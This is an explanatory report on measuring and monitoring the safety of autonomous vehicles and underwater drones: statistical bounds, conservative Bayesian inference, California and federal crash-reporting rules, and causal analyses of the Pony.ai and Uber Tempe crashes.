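A crew can set a lower bound on *d* by testing the sensors. If they wet the probes on 20 occasions and get a warning every time, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/20), or 86 percent. This raises the upper bound on leaks only from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. Because either bound could be wrong, the analyst can claim 90 percent confidence in the result, not 95. The tests must also resemble real leaks, because a drop of water on the probe doesn't show that water from a distant seal would reach it.

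Missions that depend on one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent missions. Suppose the 189 missions had come from 27 campaigns of seven, and that the weather and vehicle set-up decided whether a whole campaign was safe. The analyst would have only 27 independent trials, and the bound would be 10.5 percent per campaign. Fleets have a similar problem, because one event can affect many vehicles at once. In December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads, according to the California State Assembly. Millions of miles driven with working signals had been weak evidence of how the fleet would behave without them.

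The bound also depends on how similar the past missions were to the next one. If only ten of the 189 missions took place in similar conditions, such as strong currents, those ten give a bound of 26 percent. The other 179 help only if the analyst can argue that the currents make little difference. Autosub3's open-water missions did not help in estimating the danger of hitting the underside of an ice shelf.

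### Updates and new places

Under a strict reading of the rule, the operator must start again from zero after every change that could affect safety. Few AUV teams could gather enough evidence between changes at two dozen missions a year, but a large road fleet can for some outcomes. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a new software release was no worse than human drivers. Waymo covers that distance in less than four weeks. It would need about 16 months without a death to show the same against the national death rate, and it would probably have changed the software again by then.

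Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them by release would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that it assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road. These are reasonable grounds for using the pooled figure to measure what the service has done so far. The pooled figure is weaker evidence about the newest release, because if that release made the cars worse, the figure might not show it for a while with the earlier miles included.

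At 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 80 percent below the human benchmark, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes. At 271 million miles, it was 82 percent below. The methods changed somewhat between the two estimates, but a general decline in safety across releases would probably still have shown up.

Waymo's injury rate varied fairly little across its five areas, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. But none of these areas gets much snow, so even 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in a northern winter.

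### Combining earlier assurance with operation

Engineers usually know something about a system before it enters service, from tests, design reviews and experience with similar systems. An analyst using Bayesian inference can express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it as operating evidence comes in. However, a full prior must assign a probability to every possible rate, which is more than anyone can justify. When failures are very rare, the arbitrary parts of the prior can decide the result.

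Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and before road testing the assessor is 90 percent confident that it has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues then calculate how many miles without a death would give 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

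The least favourable prior places the 90 percent exactly on the company's target rate, *ε*, and the remaining 10 percent just above the human rate, *p*. Placing the doubt on a much higher rate would help the car, because miles without a death would soon rule that rate out. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*],

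where *θ* is the initial confidence of 0.9. A car that meets its target would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without a death, while one just worse than a human driver would do so 47 percent of the time. The two terms are then about 0.893 and 0.047, which gives 95 percent. The assessor needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now puts the 90 percent on a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. The requirement then also depends on the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one in 10^15 miles. Setting it at one in 10^12 would reduce the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles, though this choice makes no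 difference while there are no deaths.

Assessors can also use the method to carry evidence over to a new software version or city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had 90 percent confidence that the old version met its target, but can judge the new one only by comparison with the old.

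The record also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one of their cases, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred loses all confidence in the monitor, and no amount of later success restores it. If the log records only "failure", the same assessor can regain confidence, so the assessment is more favourable with the less detailed log, even though the assessor used it conservatively.

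The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that its result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the assessor doesn't specify, but it takes the 90 percent as given. With an initial confidence of 10 percent instead, the car needs 476 million miles, almost seven times as many. It is bold to claim 90 percent confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers before it has driven on public roads, particularly when it depends on machine learning that engineers can't fully verify.

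Salako and Muhammad accept that priors are hard to justify. They recommend using formal methods to obtain expert judgments and repeating the calculation when several values are defensible. The REMUS study used such a method, and the estimates from its two groups of experts still differed sixfold for an ordinary coastal mission.

The method is still useful despite this objection, because it expresses the disputed belief as a single number that a regulator can challenge. An assessor who gives the car even odds of meeting the target before road testing needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as in RAND's calculation. In this example, the method therefore reduces the driving needed only if the company can justify better starting odds.

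## Monitoring vehicle fleets through reported events

Regulators can't wait for a fleet to drive hundreds of millions of miles before judging its safety, so they require companies to report certain events as they happen and check the reports for signs of a defect or worsening safety. Regulators seldom see the logs. A rule defines the events, and the company searches its records for them and reports any it finds.

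An event can go unreported at each of these steps. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a cyclist behind it swerves into a parked car. A rule that covers only the robotaxi's own collisions excludes this crash. If the rule does cover it, the company still has to learn that it happened, and a rear camera may show it but no fault code will. An employee then has to decide whether the braking contributed. Finally, the written report may omit the most important fact, as Cruise's did when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

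### California's disengagement reports

Starting in 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. For a driverless vehicle, it was a deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly.

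The number of disengagements depended on the test drivers' instructions as well as on the car. Suppose two companies each drive the same model 100,000 miles, and each encounters five situations that the car would have handled dangerously. One company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over eight times. The first company's car appears about six times worse, although the cars are identical and the first company's testing is probably safer.

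The definition should have excluded takeovers that safety didn't require, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including "precautionary or routine interventions". A company applying the definition strictly has to judge what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in, and two companies could judge the same takeover differently.

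The last annual reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out operations under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. This gap was large by then, since Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

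New regulations ended California's disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had asked for a narrower measure to avoid reporting large numbers of routine deactivations.

The department was right that the reports were a poor way to rank companies, but they had other uses. If a company keeps its instructions, roads and type of testing roughly the same, a change in its own disengagement rate is informative. Disengagements are also far more common than serious crashes, so a change shows up sooner. And a test driver can notice mistakes the software doesn't recognise, such as when the car is about to pull out in front of a motorcycle. The department could have kept the reports and required companies to list precautionary takeovers separately.

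A better argument for abolition is that publishing the count gives companies an incentive to lower it. A company can do this by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Separate categories would reduce this incentive but wouldn't remove it, because the company would still decide which takeovers were precautionary.

### What replaced them

The new rules replace the disengagement count with three more specific measures:

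| Event | What the company must report | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
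| Hard braking | On public roads where the limit is 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher, a vehicle driving itself brakes at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer and loses at least 3 m/s | Testing with or without a driver |

Companies must also report their total mileage under both kinds of permit, so the department can calculate rates for commercial services as well as for tests. They must report crashes under both kinds too, even if the federal government drops its own crash-reporting requirement.

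The system-failure report depends on what counts as a malfunction. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the regulations, includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited". A failed laser scanner clearly qualifies. A takeover qualifies less clearly if every component works but the software misjudges where a cyclist is heading. A company could reasonably call this a system limitation rather than a malfunction and report nothing. The old reports would have included the takeover if it was needed for safety.

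Extending this measure to deployment also achieves less than it appears to from the table. The California DMV limits the measure to failures after which a test driver takes over, and a driverless taxi has no test driver. If the taxi's laser scanner fails and it parks itself safely at the kerb, the event counts as neither a reportable system failure nor an immobilisation.

Before companies had to file immobilisation reports, the department knew about such stops only through social media and the news. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority compiled a list from emergency calls, but expected it to contain only a fraction of the stops, because many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car and few are on the streets late at night to notice one. Companies must now report how long the vehicle was stopped, what they tried before a person drove it, and whether it blocked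 an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. They must also report whether several of their vehicles stopped at the same time, which could reveal a shared cause.

However, a stop counts as an immobilisation only if a person eventually has to drive or retrieve the vehicle. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a lane for 20 minutes until a remote assistant advises it to go around an obstacle, and it then drives away by itself. Under the definitions in the California DMV text, giving advice is not remote driving, so this stop is not an immobilisation. The California State Assembly uses the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco as an example of immobilisation, but adds that the stopped Waymo vehicles ultimately completed their trips. Any that did so without a human driver would not count as immobilised under the new definition, however long they had blocked the road.

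The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the car. In 2023 activists immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A regulator that knew only the monthly total might attribute these stoppages to software faults.

California added hard braking because other drivers often rear-end autonomous vehicles. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites. Cruise also had to update its software after a federal investigation into inappropriate hard braking.

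The numerical definition makes these events easy to find automatically, but any threshold excludes some events close to it. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds loses 3.2 m/s, but the braking is too short to count. Braking from 60 mph to a standstill at 4.9 m/s² is too gentle to count, although the car loses almost 27 m/s. A company's own engineers can study these excluded events.

The rule's larger omissions are streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where cars share the road with many pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles operating under a deployment permit. A car that never brakes for a pedestrian also produces no hard-braking event. So if the number of events falls after a software update, the car may have stopped reacting to plastic bags, or it may have become slower to react to people.

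Each braking report must include the type of object the system perceived, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. But if the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the report may list a pedestrian. An investigator would need the images to find the mistake.

The department can now act on weaker evidence. Under the 2018 rules, its only sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it was reluctant to use them. It can now also reduce a company's fleet, operating hours or area, or require a test driver in the car. A run of immobilisations might justify keeping a service off certain streets while the company looks for the cause, even if it wouldn't justify closing the service.

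### The federal crash-reporting order

The main national source of crash reports is the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, first issued in 2021. It applies to named manufacturers, developers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver must pay constant attention.

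A crash is reportable only if the system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a crash could go unreported because the system had just switched itself off. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly reports that the automated system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash, after a diagnostic function mistook a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location.

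The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, wants to reduce the window to 5 seconds. In its *Public Comments* (2026), it cites UN Regulation 171, which uses that period for driver assistance. A 5-second window would still have covered the Pony.ai crash, but it would miss a crash in which the system disengaged before a bend and the confused driver left the road 8 seconds later.

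At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds, so the present window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the automation. That seems acceptable for a first screening, because NHTSA can dismiss irrelevant reports but can't assess crashes it never hears about. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA kept the 30 seconds to allow for the handover and for confusion about who was driving.

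The order's latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Its present requirements are:

- For either kind of system, the company must report within five days if the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
- For automated driving systems, the five-day requirement also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed.
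- For less serious crashes of automated vehicles, the company reports the following month if it expects more than $1,000 in property damage. It must also report cheaper damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something.
- When several companies know about the same crash, usually only one has to report it.

Before the amendment, companies had to report some of the most serious crashes within one day. The amendment also ended the requirement to file monthly reports when a company had nothing to report, and updates when there was no new information.

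These changes save work, but they make the crash counts harder to interpret over time. If another driver backs into a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage, the robotaxi company may no longer have to report it. A drop in the count after June 2025 could therefore result from the new threshold or the removal of duplicates. NHTSA argues that changing the 30-second window could make trends harder to compare.

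In May 2026 the agency sought approval to continue the order for another three years. It expected about 9,600 submissions a year, made up of 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes, 5,425 first reports of automated-driving crashes, and several hundred updates. It kept the order unchanged after public comments and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

The agency declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra work involved. It also declined to require mileage, since it uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and can request mileage when it investigates. This approach works for a single alarming crash, but without mileage the public data is almost useless for calculating rates.

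The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also complains that the data lack context without vehicle numbers or mileage. It proposes dropping Level 2 reports altogether, although adding mileage would address the complaint more directly. Its objection to the workload is stronger, because companies must check every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. Under another rule, they sent the agency an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. The number of reports filed under the order is therefore a poor measure of the time spent searching.

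NHTSA publishes a list of the data's limits. Companies differ widely in what their vehicles record and transmit, so a company with better equipment may report more crashes. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. First reports can contain incomplete or unverified information, and the same crash can appear more than once. The agency therefore warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

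A company can also ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, objects most strongly to hiding the written account. It accepts protection for real trade secrets but argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Without the account, an outsider might know that an airbag deployed but not whether the car ran into someone or someone ran into it.

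### Two crashes that Ford's vehicle data did not reveal

On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 72 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph roadworks zone in Philadelphia, pushing it into a second stationary car and killing the drivers of both. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was on in both crashes, and neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or steered away.

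The reporting order covered both crashes, but Ford didn't learn of them from its vehicles. It learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an internet forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, contacted it. Ford then reported both crashes, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

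Both cars could transmit data. One of Ford's programmes collected speed, acceleration and BlueCruise status. Its data from the San Antonio car stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and its last data from the Philadelphia car came from the previous evening, before the trip began. A second programme collected the driver's gaze and attention warnings, and its data from the Philadelphia car ended 23 seconds before impact. Ford had not designed either programme to find reportable crashes, and the transmitted data did not include airbag deployment.

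The Philadelphia car also had an automatic emergency-call system, which called 911. The crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Another system could show that automation was in use, but Ford had no automatic way to link that information to the crash data. In San Antonio, the emergency-call feature had probably never been switched on.

The records left in the cars were also incomplete. The BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the data was missing. The Philadelphia car's computer saved only the last 2 seconds before impact, with forward images of 120 by 160 pixels. The NTSB and the police needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

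Ford's other reports follow the same pattern. It submitted 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Sixteen came from drivers or their representatives, and for 11 the source is unknown. Only two listed vehicle data as the source. One of these involved a Ford test of a system under development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver reported the crash. So none of the reports clearly shows that a customer's car alerted Ford.

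Tesla, by contrast, submitted 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85 percent of the national total, and listed vehicle data as the source for 83 percent of them. The NTSB figures imply that all other companies together listed vehicle data as the source for only about a quarter of their reports. Level 2 systems were also common outside Tesla, since more than half of the 2023 models from nine other major carmakers could centre the car in its lane and control its speed.

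These numbers can't show whose system is safer. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One finds 95 through its vehicles' data, and the other hears about ten from its customers. The first will seem almost ten times as dangerous. Tesla's drivers may also use their system more, or the system may really have more crashes, but nobody can separate these explanations without knowing the mileage and roughly how many crashes each company misses.

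Under NHTSA's definition, a company has "notice" of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, even if nobody has verified it. This definition is broad, but it doesn't oblige a company to look for crashes. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to have a duty to identify incidents whenever they have the technical ability to receive the data. The NTSB recommends requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically, and to record when the driver-assistance system was available and on, what warnings it gave, and any faults.

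The notification requirement matters more for monitoring, because a company can't report a crash it never hears about, however well the car recorded it. If Ford and others adopted automatic notification, their reported crash counts would probably rise sharply in the first year, and a careless reader would conclude that their cars had become more dangerous.

Ford's spokesperson replied, in a statement carried by ArcaMax, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That doesn't address the criticism of Ford's reporting. A regulator needs to know about crashes in which every component worked as designed, because the design itself may be inadequate.

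### The UN's in-service monitoring duty

The UN rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor the performance of their vehicles continuously after sale and report on it (UN News, 2026). The rules depend on this monitoring and reporting more than older vehicle rules did. When Japan's representative presented the drafts in March, he said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs).

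Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report "critical and significant occurrences". A UNECE working document summarises the accompanying guidance, which provides templates for short-term and periodic reports and covers safety performance indicators. The authority could therefore learn of a serious crash quickly, while a slow rise in minor problems would appear in the periodic reports.

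A manufacturer with Ford's data programmes would struggle to meet a duty to monitor, because it couldn't reliably tell which of its vehicles had crashed. But the new rules cover automated driving, not driver assistance such as BlueCruise. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, and the passage that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes from it applies to safety-critical occurrences "the manufacturer becomes aware of". Like the American order, that passage doesn't cover occurrences the manufacturer never learns about.

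The definitions are still disputed. The guidance links a critical occurrence to the trigger of the vehicle's crash recorder, but the UN regulation for recorders in lorries and buses has no representative threshold for a change in speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would allow, but not require, makers of heavy vehicles to set their own threshold. Two manufacturers could then report different numbers of critical occurrences even if their buses and collisions were identical.

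Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove collisions from the examples of failure to meet the safety requirements, on the grounds that other road users cause some collisions and nobody could avoid some others. That reasoning is right about fault, but applying it to the duty to report would be a mistake, because the manufacturer would then decide whether its vehicle was to blame before the authority had seen any evidence. The American order avoids this by requiring reports of qualifying crashes regardless of fault.

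### Detecting a change in the event rate

Even complete reports are hard to interpret when events are rare. Suppose a fleet normally has one reportable event a month, and the regulator investigates whenever there are four or more. If events occur independently, the probability of exactly *k* events in a month is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

where *λ* is the expected number. With *λ* = 1, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three events add up to 98.1 percent. The regulator will therefore have a false alarm in about 2 percent of months, or once every four and a half years on average.

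If a software update doubles the rate to two a month, the probability of four or more events in a month is still only about 14 percent. The alarm will take seven months on average to go off, and there is a 40 percent chance that it won't go off in the first six.

The regulator can set a lower threshold, wait longer or count something more common:

| Expected events at the normal rate | Alarm at | False alarms per check | Chance of catching a doubled rate per check |
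|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a month, checked monthly | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |
| 1 a month, checked monthly | 3 | 8.0% | 32% |
| 12 a year, checked yearly | 20 | 2.1% | 82% |
| 10 a month, checked monthly | 18 | 1.4% | 70% |

Lowering the threshold to three catches more real changes but produces about one false alarm a year. Checking a whole year's events at once works much better, but people may be exposed to the worse software for months before anyone notices. The last row shows why regulators want data on hard braking and near misses as well as crashes. More frequent events can reveal a change within weeks, provided they are related to harm.

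A running total is a compromise between monthly and yearly checks. Each month the analyst adds that month's events to the total, subtracts an allowance of 1.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Monthly counts of 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 and 3 never reach the monthly alarm level of four, but the running total reaches 5 by the sixth month. The analyst still has to choose a threshold for the total that keeps false alarms manageable.

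Unreported events make detection slower. If only half of the events reach the regulator, it will expect 0.5 reports a month. An alarm set at three reports a month then gives false alarms in 1.4 percent of months but catches a doubled rate in only 8 percent of months. The regulator also has to adjust the expected number whenever the fleet's mileage or the company's way of finding crashes changes.

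The more fleets an agency monitors, the more false alarms it will get. NHTSA says its order names 106 companies. If each company were expected to have one event a month, and four or more events in a month triggered an alarm, the agency would get about two false alarms every month. It would need a quick way to check them, such as asking for mileage and reading the account of each crash.

A regulator can sometimes act on a single report without waiting for the rate of reported events to change. One report that a driverless car had dragged a pedestrian justified an immediate investigation. For an event that serious, the speed and detail of one honest report matter more than how many months of data the regulator has.

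## Finding the cause of a failure from logs

Counts of events are little help in finding out why something went wrong. A thruster failure cut short one of NTNU's nine REMUS missions, but nobody recorded the cause or what the crew did next, so Thieme and Utne concluded that causal analysis was impossible. A few more log entries might have made that analysis possible.

### The steps of a causal analysis

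The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates aviation, shipping and rail accidents. Its *Analysis checklists* (2020) cover most of the following steps:

1. Align the clocks, using events that two recorders both captured. Suppose the ship's clock is 1.8 seconds ahead of the AUV's at launch and 3.2 seconds ahead at recovery. If the drift was steady, the analyst adds 2.5 seconds to the AUV's entries from the middle of the dive.
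2. Build a timeline from every available source, including phones, cameras, weather records, interviews and damage to the vehicle. Compare it with a normal trip, and look for expected events that are missing and for intervals that are unusually long or short.
3. List rival explanations before pursuing any of them.
4. Find the entries that would differ between those explanations.
5. Test the explanations that remain, by replaying recorded data through the software, simulating the event with one condition changed, or testing the suspect part on a bench.

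The ATSB asks whether each suspected cause existed and whether it had any influence. A worn bearing that the crew finds after recovery certainly existed, but it had no influence on the abort if a rope had already jammed the propeller.

The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident, its serious consequences or another contributing factor would probably (with a likelihood of at least 66 percent) not have occurred. According to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, investigators judge each factor by its effect on the next one in the chain, whereas inquiries into responsibility usually relate each factor to the accident itself.

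The difference can be large. Suppose investigators are 70 percent sure of each of three links: poor training led to a badly fitted seal, the seal let water into the motor, and the water stopped the thruster. If the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 34 percent. The training would count as a contributing factor under the ATSB's method, but a court would have good reason not to blame the abort on it. The ATSB's method suits its purpose of preventing future accidents.

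### Rival causes of a thruster failure

The table below applies the third and fourth steps to a failed thruster. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the NTNU mission.

| Possible cause | Vehicle's log | Crew's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling, such as weed around the propeller | Low propeller speed, high motor current | Weed on the propeller, and a shaft that turns freely once it is cleared |
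| Motor, such as a worn bearing | Low propeller speed, high motor current | Nothing on the propeller, but a stiff or rough shaft |
| Electronics, such as a failed motor controller | No motor current, although the speed command continues and the supply voltage is normal | A motor that runs normally on a spare controller |
| Power, such as a weak battery | Supply voltage that drops under load, perhaps with other devices restarting | A battery that fails a load test |

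The log would narrow the search, but someone would still have to look at the propeller and turn the shaft to tell fouling from a worn bearing. If crew members pull off the weed without recording it, they destroy the best evidence.

Likelihood ratios make this reasoning exact. For two rival causes, A and B, and a piece of evidence E:

odds of A against B after E = odds before E × *P*(E if A) / *P*(E if B).

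Suppose high motor current appears in 90 percent of fouling cases and 90 percent of bearing failures. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a high-current warning does not change the odds between the two causes. Fifty such warnings give a ratio of 1^50, which is still 1. They can make an analyst very sure that the motor was overloaded, but they provide no reason to prefer one cause to the other.

Weed on the propeller is much better evidence. Suppose the crew would find it in 70 percent of fouling cases, since some falls off during recovery, and in 5 percent of bearing failures, since the vehicle can also pick up weed at the surface. The likelihood ratio is then 14, so even odds become 14 to 1 in favour of fouling, a probability of 93 percent. If the crew looks and finds no weed, the ratio is 30/95, and even odds become about 3 to 1 in favour of a bearing failure. If nobody looks, the lack of a weed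 entry in the log is not evidence for either cause.

Repeated entries can mislead even when each one favours the same cause. Suppose a low voltage reading is twice as likely with a weak battery as with a failed controller. Ten such readings in ten seconds are not 1,024 times as likely with a weak battery, because one badly calibrated voltmeter could have produced all ten. A load test of the battery would add far more evidence than an eleventh reading. The ATSB checklists therefore cover how far the supporting evidence comes from different sources.

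Intelligence analysts use a similar method, which Dhami (2019) describes as a way to avoid confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then looks for the evidence that best separates the hypotheses. The method can't find a cause that nobody has listed. The thruster table, for example, leaves out the possibility that faulty software commanded the motor to stop. An analyst could find this in the logged speed command, but only if they thought to check it.

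### Pony.ai's rounding error

Engineers can sometimes trace a software fault to particular lines of code within hours. Pony.ai did so after its crash of 28 October 2021, in which a rounding discrepancy made the driving system shut itself down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) contains the company's own account.

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In the usual format, 0.1 plus 0.2 equals 0.30000000000000004, so a check that requires the sum to be exactly 0.3 will fail. The recall report doesn't include Pony.ai's code, but it describes an error of this general kind in a diagnostic check of the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code on the evening of the crash and updated all three affected driving systems the next day.

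This account gives the sequence of events and a two-part technical mechanism. The check raised a false alarm, and the system then shut down in a moving car without bringing it to a safe stop. Nobody was on board to take over, according to IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. If the car had braked in its lane, the same false alarm would probably have caused only an unplanned stop.

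*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on accident analysis, separates the causal factors of a single incident from the root causes that threaten future safety. The rounding error is a causal factor, while the unsafe shutdown is closer to a root cause because any other false alarm could trigger it. The remedy in the recall report covers only the location check.

The recall report also doesn't cover the organisational reasons for the failure. The flawed check first appeared in software from July 2021, so testing had missed it for more than three months. Somebody had decided that a failed check could switch off the driving system while the car was moving. An investigator would need design reviews, test plans and interviews to find out why both happened.

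### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account.

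The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an investigator with only a fault log would have found nothing. The mission data contained what the software had perceived:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
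| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

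The car's automated driving system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

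Removing the one-second delay before braking would have achieved little on its own, judging by a rough calculation from the logged speeds. Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within that limit, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The system's failure to predict her path several seconds earlier mattered more than the delay.

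### Evidence from outside the driving system

The driving data also recorded that the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, but not why she reacted so late. She told investigators that she had put her own phone in her purse before driving and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Three other records contradicted her:

- The tablet's data contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes.
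- A camera facing the driver's seat showed her looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The phone itself was out of view.
- Records that the police obtained from video-streaming companies showed that a television programme had been streaming to her account throughout the trip.

One record shows that the phone was playing a programme, and an independent record shows that the driver was looking down. Together, they make it very likely that she was watching the programme. Either record alone would be weaker evidence, because the phone could have been playing unwatched or she could have been looking at something else.

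Another recording, the video from the forward-facing cameras, could easily have misled investigators into thinking that no driver could have seen the woman in time. She becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, the police drove the same car towards an officer who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

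The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road. At that rate, an operator who noticed the woman three seconds before impact and took 1.5 seconds to react would have stopped the car several metres short of her.

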